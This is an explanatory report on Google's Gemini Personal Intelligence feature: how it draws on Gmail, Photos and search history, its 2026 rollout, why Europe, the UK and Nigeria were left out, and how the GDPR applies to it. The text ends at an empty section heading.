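# The exclusion of Europe and the UK from Gemini's Personal Intelligence in April 2026

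## What Personal Intelligence does and how it was first released

Personal Intelligence is a feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. When a user turns it on, Gemini can answer questions using their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past Google searches. Google released it in the United States in January 2026, at first only for paying subscribers. On 14 April 2026, Google extended it to most of the world but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

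The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the 27 European Union (EU) countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two EU laws are relevant to a feature that combines personal data in this way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the EU's rules on personal data, and the UK has its own version, the UK GDPR. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on the largest digital platforms, including several owned by Google.

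### A request at the tyre shop

Gemini could already look things up in a user's account before 2026. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the technical paper Google published alongside the feature, gives the example of a user tagging Gmail in a question to ask for flight details. Gemini was weaker at using several sources together. Android Authority described the older version as able to fetch an email or a photo but not to combine information from them.

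*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), Google's launch post, illustrates the change with an example from Josh Woodward, the vice-president in charge of the Gemini app. Woodward needed new tyres for a 2019 Honda minivan. In line at the shop, he realised he did not know the size and asked Gemini. He conceded that any chatbot can find that specification, but Gemini also suggested two kinds of tyre, one for daily driving and one for all-weather use, and referred to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos. It added ratings and prices for each tyre. When Woodward needed the van's number plate at the counter, Gemini read it from a picture in Photos. It also searched Gmail to identify the van's trim.

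In this story, Gemini only had to find the number plate, which was a stored fact. For the tyre recommendation, it inferred from holiday pictures how the family uses its car, which Woodward had not spelled out in his question. He named both abilities, retrieving details and reasoning across sources, as the core of the feature.

Woodward said Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it took from the user's apps. This does not guarantee a list of sources, but Woodward said a user who sees no explanation can ask for one. A user can also correct a wrong assumption in the chat or have Gemini write the answer again without personal data.

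A language model can use only what fits into its context window, the amount of material it can take in for a single request. Gemini 3, the model used at launch, had a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Venkatachary noted that a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. To work within this limit, Google uses a technique it calls "context packing", which picks out the relevant pieces of a user's data and condenses them.

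Gemini first determines whether a question calls for personal data. If it doesn't, Gemini gives a quick, unpersonalised answer. If it does, the model sends searches to a separate retrieval system, the Personal Intelligence engine. This engine draws on earlier Google work on dense retrieval, which matches items by meaning instead of by shared words. Venkatachary's example was a request for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini looks for the trip in recent emails, then for past restaurant bookings as a guide to taste, and may add saved places, earlier chats, searches and YouTube history before writing a list. He presented this as a change of architecture, towards products that treat personal information as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction".

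### Where it goes wrong

Google was fairly open about the feature's failures. Woodward warned of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics. In his example, a parent has hundreds of photos from a golf course, and Gemini may conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there because their son does.

Venkatachary described the problems in more detail, including what he called "tunnel vision", where a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee. Gemini may also confuse people, so a receipt for heavy metal tickets that a user bought as a present for their brother may lead to concert suggestions for the user. It can mistake a mother for a grandmother, treat a future application deadline as past, or propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It tends to treat purchases as final, so it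 may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned. Corrections don't always last, so someone who has said they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

These examples show the kinds of mistake Google knew about, but not how often they happen, because Venkatachary gave no error rates. There has been little independent testing. Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* describes how one reviewer found the personalisation distracting and left it off. Several of the mistakes are more than an inconvenience because they involve false information about identifiable people, some of whom (the brother, the former partner) never turned the feature on.

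### Controls

Personal Intelligence is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. According to Google's help page from when the feature was for subscribers only, users had to be at least 18, live in the US, pay for a Google AI plan, use Gemini in English and sign in with a personal account. Work, school and supervised accounts did not qualify. Users could connect four groups of data: Google Workspace (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and related services), Photos, YouTube, and "Search services", which included Search, Maps and Shopping.

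Users often had to turn on other settings before connecting an app. To use Photos, they had to enable Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, then tell Google which face was their own and let it estimate where pictures without location data were taken. According to the same help page, the Photos connection was not available in all regions.

After setup, Gemini personalises every new chat by default, though the user can switch this off for a single conversation or use a temporary chat, which Gemini neither personalises nor remembers. To remove a fact, the user has to disconnect the app that holds it and delete every chat that mentions it, because Gemini can otherwise find it in whichever source remains. Woodward said that Gemini aims not to raise assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health unprompted, but will discuss the data if the user asks.

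### What Google trains on

Google's main promise at launch was that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Woodward said that the company trains on limited information, such as prompts and the model's responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. In his example, Gemini uses the picture of the number plate and the emails about the van to produce the answer, but they do not become training material. The model is supposed to learn that it can locate a number plate when someone asks for one.

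The word "directly" is an important qualification. In the paper published the same month, Venkatachary gave a longer list of training material, which includes "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini used to answer a prompt. In the November 2026 version of its help page *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google explained that when an email or file is short, or especially relevant to the question, "the summary may just be the email or file". So Google does not train on whole inboxes, but it can train on the text of a particular email if Gemini used it for an answer. For the version in Google Search, Google said on another help page that it may use data from connected apps to improve its services for everyone, including by training generative AI models.

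Personal Intelligence required a setting called Keep Activity, which saves a user's chats. The August version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says the same setting lets Google use saved chats for training and have human reviewers read some of them. Google detaches reviewed chats from the account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Turning Keep Activity off stopped the training but also cut Gemini off from Gmail and the rest of Workspace, so users could not refuse training and still have Gemini draw on their email. Google also said in August that it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users if that changed.

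Google moved to separate chat history from training only late in the year. McNeal (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, that new settings due in the following weeks would let users everywhere keep their chat history while opting out of training. The same update extended how long Google stores chats when history is off, from 72 hours to around two months.

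### Personal Intelligence and Memories

Personal Intelligence is easy to confuse with another Gemini personalisation setting, which lets Gemini learn from a user's earlier conversations with it. Someone who has discussed a favourite comic book, for example, might later get a party theme based on its characters. Google introduced this setting in August 2025, five months before Personal Intelligence, and called it "past chats" until 26 March 2026, when it announced a new name. It appears as "memories" in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) and as "memory" in the accompanying post, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). This report uses "Memories".

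Memories covers what a user has typed or said to Gemini, while Personal Intelligence draws on connected services, which may hold other people's messages and years of data the user stored for other purposes. Memories is the older setting, and Google's launch post, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, described it as on by default. Connecting apps always requires a choice. The two settings operate separately, so if Memories is on, Google explains, Gemini keeps using past chats whatever the user decides about connected apps.

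Google's own presentation has made it harder to distinguish Personal Intelligence from Gemini's use of past chats. Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, lists past chats under the same heading as Gmail and Photos, and the switch that turns off Personal Intelligence for one conversation also turns off past chats. Sanglaji's post described Personal Intelligence as drawing on Gmail, Photos, Search history and past Gemini chats. Google later announced Memories in Britain in a post titled *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for news of Personal Intelligence, although Memories uses no connected apps.

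A report of access to a Gemini feature outside the US therefore does not necessarily show access to Personal Intelligence. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a November 2026 tool that lists what Gemini remembers about a user and allows edits. Google officially offered it to paying adults in the US, but *Android Authority* found it working on a free account abroad. That finding is evidence about Memories. A user who can ask Gemini to find an email may not have Personal Intelligence either, because people who had already connected Gemini to Google's apps and did not switch to the new version kept the older connections, which offer only basic retrieval.

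### The US release

Woodward announced Personal Intelligence on 14 January 2026 as a beta for US subscribers to Google AI Pro and AI Ultra, which cost $19.99 and $249.99 a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google's release notes date the feature to 20 January, which is consistent with Woodward's statement that access would roll out over the following week. The announcement is the better date for the launch.

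On 22 January, Google then added the feature to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, again for US subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings its Personal Intelligence personalization technology to AI Mode* (2026). This narrower version was an experiment, offered in English and able to connect only to Gmail and Google Photos, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. In one of Google's examples, a user searches for a coat, and AI Mode could take the destination and month of travel from a flight confirmation in Gmail and suggest something windproof for Chicago in March.

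Free users in the US followed on 17 March. According to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026), the feature became available to them in AI Mode that day and began rolling out gradually in the Gemini app and in Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into Google's browser. MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* noted that connecting apps remained off by default. Business and education accounts remained ineligible. Google repeated the short form of its training promise, which gave prompts and responses as examples and did not mention summaries or excerpts.

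The subscriber-only period in the US had lasted about two months. Woodward had said in January that Google was starting with a small group to learn and would expand over time to the free tier and more countries, but he did not say which countries or in what order. On 26 March, Google introduced a related feature, tools for importing memories and chat history from rival assistants. In a footnote to her post, Sanglaji listed users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland as not yet having access, an early sign of separate treatment for Europe.

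## Which countries were left out in April 2026

On Tuesday 14 April 2026, Google opened Personal Intelligence to paying users outside the US, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* listed the same exceptions and added "for now". According to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026), the feature now worked in every language Gemini supports, and subscribers to AI Plus, a cheaper plan, could use it as well as those on Pro and Ultra. Google said "a broader rollout to free users" would follow within weeks.

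### Who got access

Google announced the expansion partly through posts for individual regions. For the Malaysian post, it reused most of Woodward's January text but replaced the tyre shop with a school holiday in Penang. In the new example, Gemini finds the family's travel bookings in Gmail and arranges them in a timeline, retrieves a screenshot of a map to a café from Photos, and suggests a place to eat based on a YouTube video the user watched. The privacy terms were the same as in the US, and Google announced no special version for Malaysia.

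Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* announces the feature for all subscribers in the region and does not mention training. Arab News' *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app across Arab region* (2026) is dated 14 April. Al Bawaba's *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in the Arab World* (2026) is dated 16 April, but it reproduces a press release that uses the word "today", so 14 April is the better date for the launch.

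Google may have left Syria out of this phase. Particle News' *Google expands Gemini's Personal Intelligence to Canada and the Arab world*, an aggregator's summary, reports that it did. Google's own post makes no such exception, and its later lists of excluded markets do not include Syria. Only subscribers to Google's AI plans qualified, so both accounts could be right if Google did not sell those plans in Syria, but this is a guess.

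Users outside the US did not get all the features Americans had. One feature lets Gemini use a person's Google Photos library to generate pictures of them and their family. As late as 28 November, Google described it as available to eligible users in the US.

Free users seem to have waited longer than Google first suggested. On 26 May, six weeks after the announcement, Google's product page still listed a subscription as a requirement in the small print at the foot. By 20 August, Google had removed that requirement from the Canadian version of the page. Google may have updated the small print late, so these dates only roughly indicate when free accounts gained access.

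Users who relied on Google's Gemini release notes or Woodward's launch post would not have learned that Google had expanded Personal Intelligence globally, or that it had left any countries out. The release notes include the January launch, but in August they still had no entry for April. In September, the launch post still described a beta in the US, with other countries to follow "over time".

### The European exclusion

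The exclusion covered 32 countries: the 30 members of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Five of them are outside the EU, so "the EU" is too narrow a label. Android Authority's summary called the exception "European markets", which is slightly too broad because Google launched the feature in Ukraine.

dev.ua's *Google launched "Personalized Intelligence" in Gemini in Ukraine* cites Google's blog for the launch and gives the same terms as elsewhere, with paying subscribers first and free users in the coming weeks. Melnychenko, in *"Personalised Intelligence" in Gemini is now available to users in Ukraine*, adds that Google was releasing it gradually over the course of the day to personal accounts. Ukraine has applied to join the EU but is not a member of the EEA.

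Serbia and Turkey are in the same position. Google did not list either as an exception, so subscribers in both countries appear to have qualified. The evidence is weaker than for Ukraine because it rests only on their absence from the list. An unlisted country may still lack the feature for another reason, as the uncertainty over Syria shows.

Language does not explain which countries Google left out. The feature had been limited to English in the US, but from 14 April it worked in all of Gemini's languages. Subscribers could use it in French in Montreal but not in Paris. The exclusion also covered the UK and Ireland, where the original English version would have served most people.

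More than 500 million people live in the 32 excluded countries, about 450 million of them in the EU. The exclusion affected far fewer of them in April, because the feature was open only to adults who paid for a Google AI plan and used a personal account. It affected many more once Google dropped the subscription requirement elsewhere.

### Nigeria, South Korea and Australia

Accounts of the April expansion differ on which countries outside Europe were excluded. Android Authority and Thurrott named none. A day later, Creative Collaboration's *Gemini's smartest feature expands globally, but not everywhere* (2026), a repost of an Android Police article, added Nigeria and Korea to the European exclusions. A blog post, nnewstech's *Gemini "Personal Intelligence" Goes Global* (2026), listed Nigeria, South Korea and Australia, citing the technology site 9to5Google.

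The blog alone would be poor evidence that Australia was left out, but ustack.app's *Personal Intelligence from Gemini* lists the same three countries. It is an entry in a product directory that restates the questions and answers on Google's product page. A copy of the entry from 28 April describes a global release with six exceptions: South Korea, Australia, the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria.

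By 26 May, Google's own page used almost the same sentence, but its list was "the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, and Nigeria". The directory has these four names in the same order, after South Korea and Australia. The most likely explanation is that Google's page originally listed all six and that Google removed South Korea and Australia when it opened the feature there.

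All the sources list the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as left out, and the table shows any other countries each one lists. For ustack.app and Google, the date is that of a saved copy of the page.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Nigeria | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Android Authority | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 14 April | Thurrott | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
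| 15 April | Creative Collaboration | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed |
| April | nnewstech | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 28 April | ustack.app | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 26 May | Google | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| 20 August | Google, Canadian page | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| 14 October | Google, Australian page | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| 28 November | Google | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |

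South Korea and Australia therefore seem to have waited six weeks at most. The evidence for South Korea is slightly better, since three sources name it and only two name Australia. It is less clear when the wait ended. Blockchain.News' *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence Global Rollout* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini account on X announced on 24 April that subscribers "in more countries" could now connect their apps. That could have been a second wave of countries or a repeat of the news from ten days earlier. The directory still named South Korea and Australia on 28 April, but its editors may have copied Google's text earlier and not checked it again.

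Nigeria was indeed excluded. Android Police listed it the day after the announcement, and Google's page still did at the end of November. This was probably not a clerical error, because Google left out the same four markets in July when it expanded Gemini Spark, an agent that runs errands for users (The Next Web, 2026, citing PPC Land). Android Authority and Thurrott probably took their shorter list from Google's announcement, while the longer lists came from the details on Google's product page.

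The phrase "for now" in Thurrott's report suggested that the exclusion was temporary. On its product page, Google did not call it temporary or say when it would end.

### How Google decides where a user is

Before the expansion, Google told users on its help page that they had to be "in the US", but did not explain whether this meant their current location, their country of residence, or the country on record for their account. It also gave no rule for travellers, so subscribers could not tell from the page whether a Canadian would lose access during a trip to France or a French user would gain it during a trip to Canada.

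Two posts on Workalizer's blog for Google Workspace users suggest that access to Gemini depends on the user's account as well as their connection. *Navigating Gemini's Regional Restrictions* discusses a complaint from someone who could not open Gemini on a personal account. A VPN, which makes a device appear to be in another country, often fails in such cases, and the post attributes this to signals from the account's past use. *Troubleshooting Gemini Availability* covers people in a supported country who are told that Gemini is unavailable in their region, and attributes the problem to region flags attached to their accounts.

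If Workalizer is right, crossing a border would not necessarily change what a user can do. But both posts are interpretations of complaints from Google's support forums, and they concern access to Gemini as a whole. Google may apply a different test to Personal Intelligence.

Individual users' experiences are a poor guide to where Google offers Personal Intelligence. Someone in London who has it may be using an account that Google associates with the US. Because Google released the feature in phases, a user in Kuala Lumpur who lacked it in mid-April may just not have received it yet.

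## The reasons Google and observers gave

Google gave no reason with its list of excluded markets or on its product page. Android Authority reported the exclusion in April without explaining it. Observers offered their own explanations, usually EU law, and rarely cited a source.

### What Google said

In March, a user asked Google's Nick Fox whether the company had forgotten paying subscribers outside the US. Fox replied "working on it, stay tuned", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Working" On Expanding AI Mode Personal Intelligence Globally* (2026). The exchange was about the AI Mode version of Personal Intelligence, and Fox did not say what work remained.

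Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, came closer to the legal question in a speech to a conference of privacy professionals on 30 March, two weeks before the expansion. In *Evolving expectations of what's possible*, Walker (2026) used Personal Intelligence as a leading example of where AI was heading. He said that notices, consents and dashboards have an important place but "can't be the whole solution", and he wanted data protection frameworks to "evolve along with our tools". He named no law or region and did not mention that Google was about to leave Europe out, though his remarks sound like a complaint about European-style consent rules. The speech shows that Google thought existing privacy rules suited such products badly, but not that those rules caused the exclusion.

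Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal also explained to The Verge in April how Gemini uses labels in Google Photos to recognise a user's friends and family before it draws them, but this explanation does not concern Europe (Peters, *Gemini can now pull from Google Photos to generate personalized images*).

Google was no more forthcoming later in the year. The Next Web (TNW)'s *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Google named no countries when it brought Personal Intelligence to Gemini Live, its voice assistant, in August. Two weeks later, TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) noted that Google had given no reason for keeping its Spark agent out of the same European markets. TNW contrasted this with Apple, which had publicly blamed EU demands for the absence of its rebuilt Siri.

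A similar statement from Google would have helped explain the exclusion, but it would not have been conclusive. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, rejected Apple's account. A Commission official said Apple "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday", according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

### The 2025 dispute over AI Overviews

Google had been much more willing to explain a European delay a year earlier. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, appeared in the US in May 2024. In late March 2025, Google launched them in Switzerland and eight EU countries (Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain) but held them back in the other 19 EU countries. In *Google's AI feature on hold in most EU member states*, Kroet put the EU's delay at nine months and quoted an unnamed Google executive, who said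 that rules including the AI Act, the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, "hold back the launch of innovative features".

Those three laws apply in both France and Ireland, so they cannot by themselves explain why Google launched in Ireland but not in France. Kroet mentioned France's strict national rules on copyright and neighbouring rights, which protect publishers among others. But Google excluded every EEA country from Personal Intelligence, which suggests a cause that applies across the region.

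Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025), wrote in a September 2025 submission to the Commission's review of the DMA that it had delayed AI Mode in the EU "due to regulatory uncertainty", and warned that Europeans were becoming second-class digital citizens. More relevant to Personal Intelligence, it said that about 3,000 people, mostly engineers, had spent two years building the consent choices that Article 5(2) of the DMA requires when a gatekeeper combines personal data across services. It complained that there was "no proven demand" for these choices and that users found them disruptive. The figure is the company's own, from a document that argues for lighter rules, but it shows that Google considered this kind of consent burdensome seven months before it released a feature built on combining data.

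Two months later, Debbie Weinstein, who runs Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, cited the slow European launches of AI Overviews and AI Mode in a Brussels speech, *Building Europe's AI future, together* (Weinstein, 2025). She counted more than 100 EU regulations on the digital economy since 2019 and asked for simpler ones. When Google joined the EU's code of practice for AI models, it feared instead that the code and the AI Act would slow deployment by departing from copyright law, delaying approvals and exposing trade secrets.

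These statements make a legal explanation for the April exclusion plausible, because Google had given one for two other products within the previous year or so. They do not show which law might have caused it, since the executive named three laws, Alphabet's submission focused on the DMA, and the objections to the code had little to do with personal data. Each time, Google was also arguing for changes to the rules, which gave it a reason to blame them.

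European consumer groups disputed that anyone was worse off. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Kroet, in *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*, that if companies cannot guarantee that their products respect the law, "then consumers are not missing out". He added that such products are not yet safe to release in the EU. His argument covers a product that would break the law, but not a lawful one that a company withholds because compliance is costly or the rules are unclear. Google's complaint was closer to the second case.

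Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, said that people using Facebook do not expect the company to train AI on their data, and that AI tools of this kind push data protection into the background. Euroconsumers, which represents consumers in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, took a position between BEUC's and Google's. It reported that one in three people in its survey were very concerned about the growth of AI, but it also asked the authorities for clearer guidance so that Europeans would not be "deprived from AI innovation". Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, called the late launches a sign that the EU's approach "needs recalibration". All of them were speaking in 2025 about other products, not Personal Intelligence.

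### What observers blamed

The vaguest explanation is privacy regulation in general. In *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, Simons (2026) wrote in December that Tasks, the renamed Spark, was missing from Europe "ostensibly due to privacy regulations". This was the reporter's inference about a related product. Woodward, quoted in the article, said only that Google hoped to enable Tasks for Europe next.

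Delphi Digital, a cryptocurrency research firm, gave a fuller argument in the week of the launch. It named the GDPR's consent rules, the DMA's limits on combining data and the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, and wrote that all three "hit at the same seam". It reasoned that an assistant becomes more useful as it connects more of a person's data, but each connection raises more legal questions, until it is cheaper to hold back the launch. This explanation is plausible and fits Alphabet's complaint about the 3,000 people, but Delphi Digital cited no documents or anyone at Google. The explanation also supported the firm's own argument that regional splits like this create demand for decentralised AI.

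TNW was more cautious about the DMA. Its August article said that Article 5(2) covers some of the apps Personal Intelligence reads but not others. It called this an open question about the feature and did not claim that this had kept Google out of Europe. If consent under the DMA was the obstacle, a European version should eventually appear with separate consent screens for the services the law covers. A launch on the same terms as in Canada would count against this explanation.

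FoxxeLabs' *Google Excludes EEA from Personal Intelligence* blames the exclusion on the AI Act alone. The post claims that Personal Intelligence falls into the Act's high-risk category and that Google chose to withhold it rather than comply. Its only stated source is an "EU AI Act Implementation Tracker". It describes the feature as a system for "autonomous task automation and reasoning", which fits Spark better than a tool that answers questions from a user's email and photos. By the post's own account, the deadline for high-risk systems was still months away in April. The AI Act is also EU law, so it does not explain why Google left out the UK. FoxxeLabs also asserts, without evidence, that this was not a phased rollout.

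Two other sites attributed the exclusion to unfinished regulatory reviews. corsummit (2026) called it "almost certainly a consequence of pending regulatory reviews", without naming any. nnewstech also cited regulatory and compliance reviews, and added the AI Act and the GDPR. These claims are of little use without the name of an authority or a case.

According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission began work on 27 January 2026 on how Google must let rival AI services use 11 Android features, and adopted its decision on 16 July. The proceedings were therefore open in April, but they do not explain the exclusion well. They concerned rivals' access to Android, not whether Gemini may read a user's Gmail, they had no force in the UK, and the exclusion continued after they ended.

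A privacy regulator's review would fit better, and one has become public before. In 2023, Google delayed the European launch of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised questions. Fortune (2023) quoted the regulator's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, as saying Google had made "a number of changes" as a result. A similar statement about Personal Intelligence from the Irish regulator or the UK's Information Commissioner's Office would confirm corsummit's guess. Regulators can ask questions privately, so the lack of such a statement would not rule out a review.

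The GDPR is the only law observers named that has a direct counterpart in the UK, so privacy explains the UK's exclusion somewhat better than the DMA or the AI Act does. The difference is modest because Google may have grouped the UK and Switzerland with the EEA for convenience. No European law explains Nigeria's exclusion or the short wait in South Korea that Creative Collaboration reported. Either separate reasons applied in those countries, or Google used a broader test that it has not described.

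### Explanations outside the law

Google may have been releasing the feature in stages. Woodward had said in January that it would start with a small group, and Walker described the same method in March, with trusted testers first, then more people, and feedback at every step. Search Engine Roundtable thought Google had always planned a later global release, because it often launches in the US first.

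A staged rollout explains why the US came first better than it explains which countries were left out in April. Google opened the feature to most of the world at once, rather than testing it in a few countries at a time, and left out a group of neighbouring countries with closely related privacy laws. Google does not hold back every AI product from Europe. TNW noted in September that European subscribers got new voice tools, an image editor and a spreadsheet app builder, but not Spark. The case for staging would be stronger if Google brought Personal Intelligence to Europe unchanged and without visible dealings with regulators.

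Google may also have decided that Europe was not yet worth the effort. Low demand is an unlikely reason, since Google launched in far smaller markets on the same day. TNW also noted that European subscribers pay the same prices for plans that lack Spark. The cost of a European version is a more convincing commercial reason, but much of that cost would come from legal work, so this explanation is partly the same as Delphi Digital's.

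In *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, Sattelberg (2026) reported in October that Google would use Gmail and Photos data to target ads to users who had Personal Intelligence turned on. This makes each additional user more valuable to Google, which gives it a reason to include Europe, but it may also make European consent harder to obtain. The report came six months after the exclusion and does not show what Google considered in April. Internal estimates of revenue and compliance costs would be direct evidence of that, and they could emerge in litigation or an investigation.

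The most suspicious explanation is that Google withheld the feature to pressure regulators. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reported that during the earlier delay of AI Overviews, many European policymakers believed American companies were slowing releases to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, told CEPA that nobody was stopping Google from launching, and that a wait of up to half a year was acceptable if it meant regulators could be sure.

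Google was campaigning against the rules in 2026. In January, its competition counsel Clare Kelly told Android Authority (2026) that further DMA requirements would "compromise user privacy, security, and innovation". Walker said in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that the Commission's approach "continues to break everyday products". Google had already used its delayed launches as an argument against the rules in 2025.

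But it does not seem to have done so with Personal Intelligence, and withholding a feature puts little pressure on regulators if nobody mentions it. Google could have raised the matter privately, but excluding Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria would have gained it little in Brussels. Google's handling of Gemini on Android also fits the bargaining explanation poorly. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Apple sought an agreement with regulators before launching its new Siri in the EU, while Google launched Gemini's Android features there first and dealt with the consequences later. Those features would have been an obvious choice to withhold if Google had wanted leverage. The bargaining explanation would gain support if Google cited Personal Intelligence in a submission to the Commission, or launched it soon after winning a concession.

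TNW's September article suggested a less obvious incentive. The Commission requires Google to let rival assistants on Android match what Gemini can do, and rivals in Europe cannot compare themselves with an agent that Google does not sell there. TNW was writing about Spark and presented no evidence that Google had reasoned this way. The incentive would apply to Personal Intelligence only to the extent that the Commission's order covers that feature, and it would not explain the UK's exclusion.

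## What data protection law and the AI Act require

None of these laws bans an AI assistant from reading its user's email, but the GDPR sets conditions, and an opt-in switch meets only some of them. The AI Act had little bearing on this kind of feature in April 2026.

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks Gemini for directions to her doctor's appointment. Gemini searches her Gmail and finds a confirmation from an oncology clinic. It reads the time and address and starts navigation in Google Maps. The email also names the doctor. The woman's sister booked the appointment and forwarded the confirmation, adding a line about her own treatment at the same clinic.

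### The user's own data

Google needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR before Gemini can process a user's email. Consent is one of six possible bases, but Google mainly relies on another, the performance of a contract. In October 2026, it told users covered by EU or UK law that it processes data from services they connect to Gemini on this basis. It named consent as the basis for certain other features, such as voice recognition and Memory, the setting that draws on past chats. Google therefore does not necessarily treat a user's choice to connect an app as consent in the legal sense.

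In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on the contract basis only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service. The court doubted that personalised content was indispensable to a social network. Google has a better argument in the clinic example, because Gemini must find the appointment before it can give directions. The argument is weaker when Gemini personalises an answer without being asked, as with the Australian itinerary built around coffee.

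If Google relied on consent instead, that consent would have to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 7, Google would also have to be able to prove that users had consented, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. A switch that is off by default meets much of this standard. In Gemini, users can choose apps one by one or press "Connect all". They have less control in Search, where, according to Google, connecting Gmail or Photos opens that app to all Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, asks for separate consent for each purpose, so a European version would probably need more than one switch.

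Google has made a similar change before. On 30 April 2026, according to a log of revisions to its Gemini notice, Google named consent as its legal basis for Memory and removed wording that had limited personalisation from past chats to users outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.

The clinic's email raises a harder issue because it contains health data. The GDPR's definition includes information about health care that reveals something about a person's health, and the Court of Justice reads it broadly. In 2024 the court applied it to online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell, even those that need no prescription. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Those exceptions do not include a contract or a company's legitimate interests, so the basis Google gives for connected apps is not enough for this email. The realistic exception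 is explicit consent, which requires an express statement from the user. A button labelled only "Connect" probably would not obtain that consent, but Google could use a setup screen that states that Gemini will read emails about the user's health and asks for a yes or no.

As a partial safeguard, Gemini does not use certain sensitive information, such as health data, unless the user explicitly requests it, according to Briefly's *Gemini can now scan your photos, email, and more to provide*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. The woman in the example does request it, which is good evidence that she wants Gemini to read this email. But Gemini has to find the email by searching a mailbox that may hold years of other medical correspondence. In the Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects a mixed set of data without separating it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under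 Article 9. It is uncertain how far that ruling applies here, because searching messages Google already stores is not the same as collecting new data.

### Other people in the inbox

The woman can agree to the use of her own data, but she cannot agree on behalf of the doctor or her sister. Google relies on legitimate interests to process data about other people that users ask Gemini to retrieve, giving the example of summarising an email from a named contact. Article 6 allows this if the interest is genuine, the processing is necessary, and the other person's rights do not outweigh the interest. Google would probably pass that test for the doctor's name and work address.

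The EDPB considered a similar problem in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. An app that reads a customer's bank account also receives the names of everyone who paid the customer or received money from them. The EDPB called these people "silent parties". It accepted that a company could process their data to serve the customer, but opposed reusing it for other purposes. An inbox usually reveals much more about silent parties than a bank statement does.

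The sister's line about her treatment is the most difficult part of the example because it is health data, she has not consented, and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the woman may read the message freely, but the exemption does not cover companies that provide the tools. On a strict reading, Google has no clear legal ground for letting Gemini process that line. The same reading would also cast doubt on ordinary email search, which European regulators have long tolerated, so it is a poor predictor of what they would do. Still, Google would have to solve the problem through design, for example by having Gemini ignore sensitive details about anyone but the user, because no setting in the woman's account can solve it.

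Personal Intelligence makes this issue more prominent than the older connected apps did. Google's example of the email from a named contact is the kind of simple request Gemini could already handle, and Google claims a legal basis for it in Europe. With Personal Intelligence, however, Google promised American users "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To connect Photos, users also had to turn on Face Groups, although the friends in their pictures had made no choice about it. Article 9 applies to biometric data used to identify people as well as to health data.

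The EU's ePrivacy Directive also protects email. It forbids the interception or surveillance of communications without the consent of "the users concerned", which could mean the sender as well as the recipient. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule still applies once a message has arrived. A recipient who asks a tool to read a delivered email is in a stronger legal position than a company that scans messages on its own initiative.

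### What happens to the email afterwards

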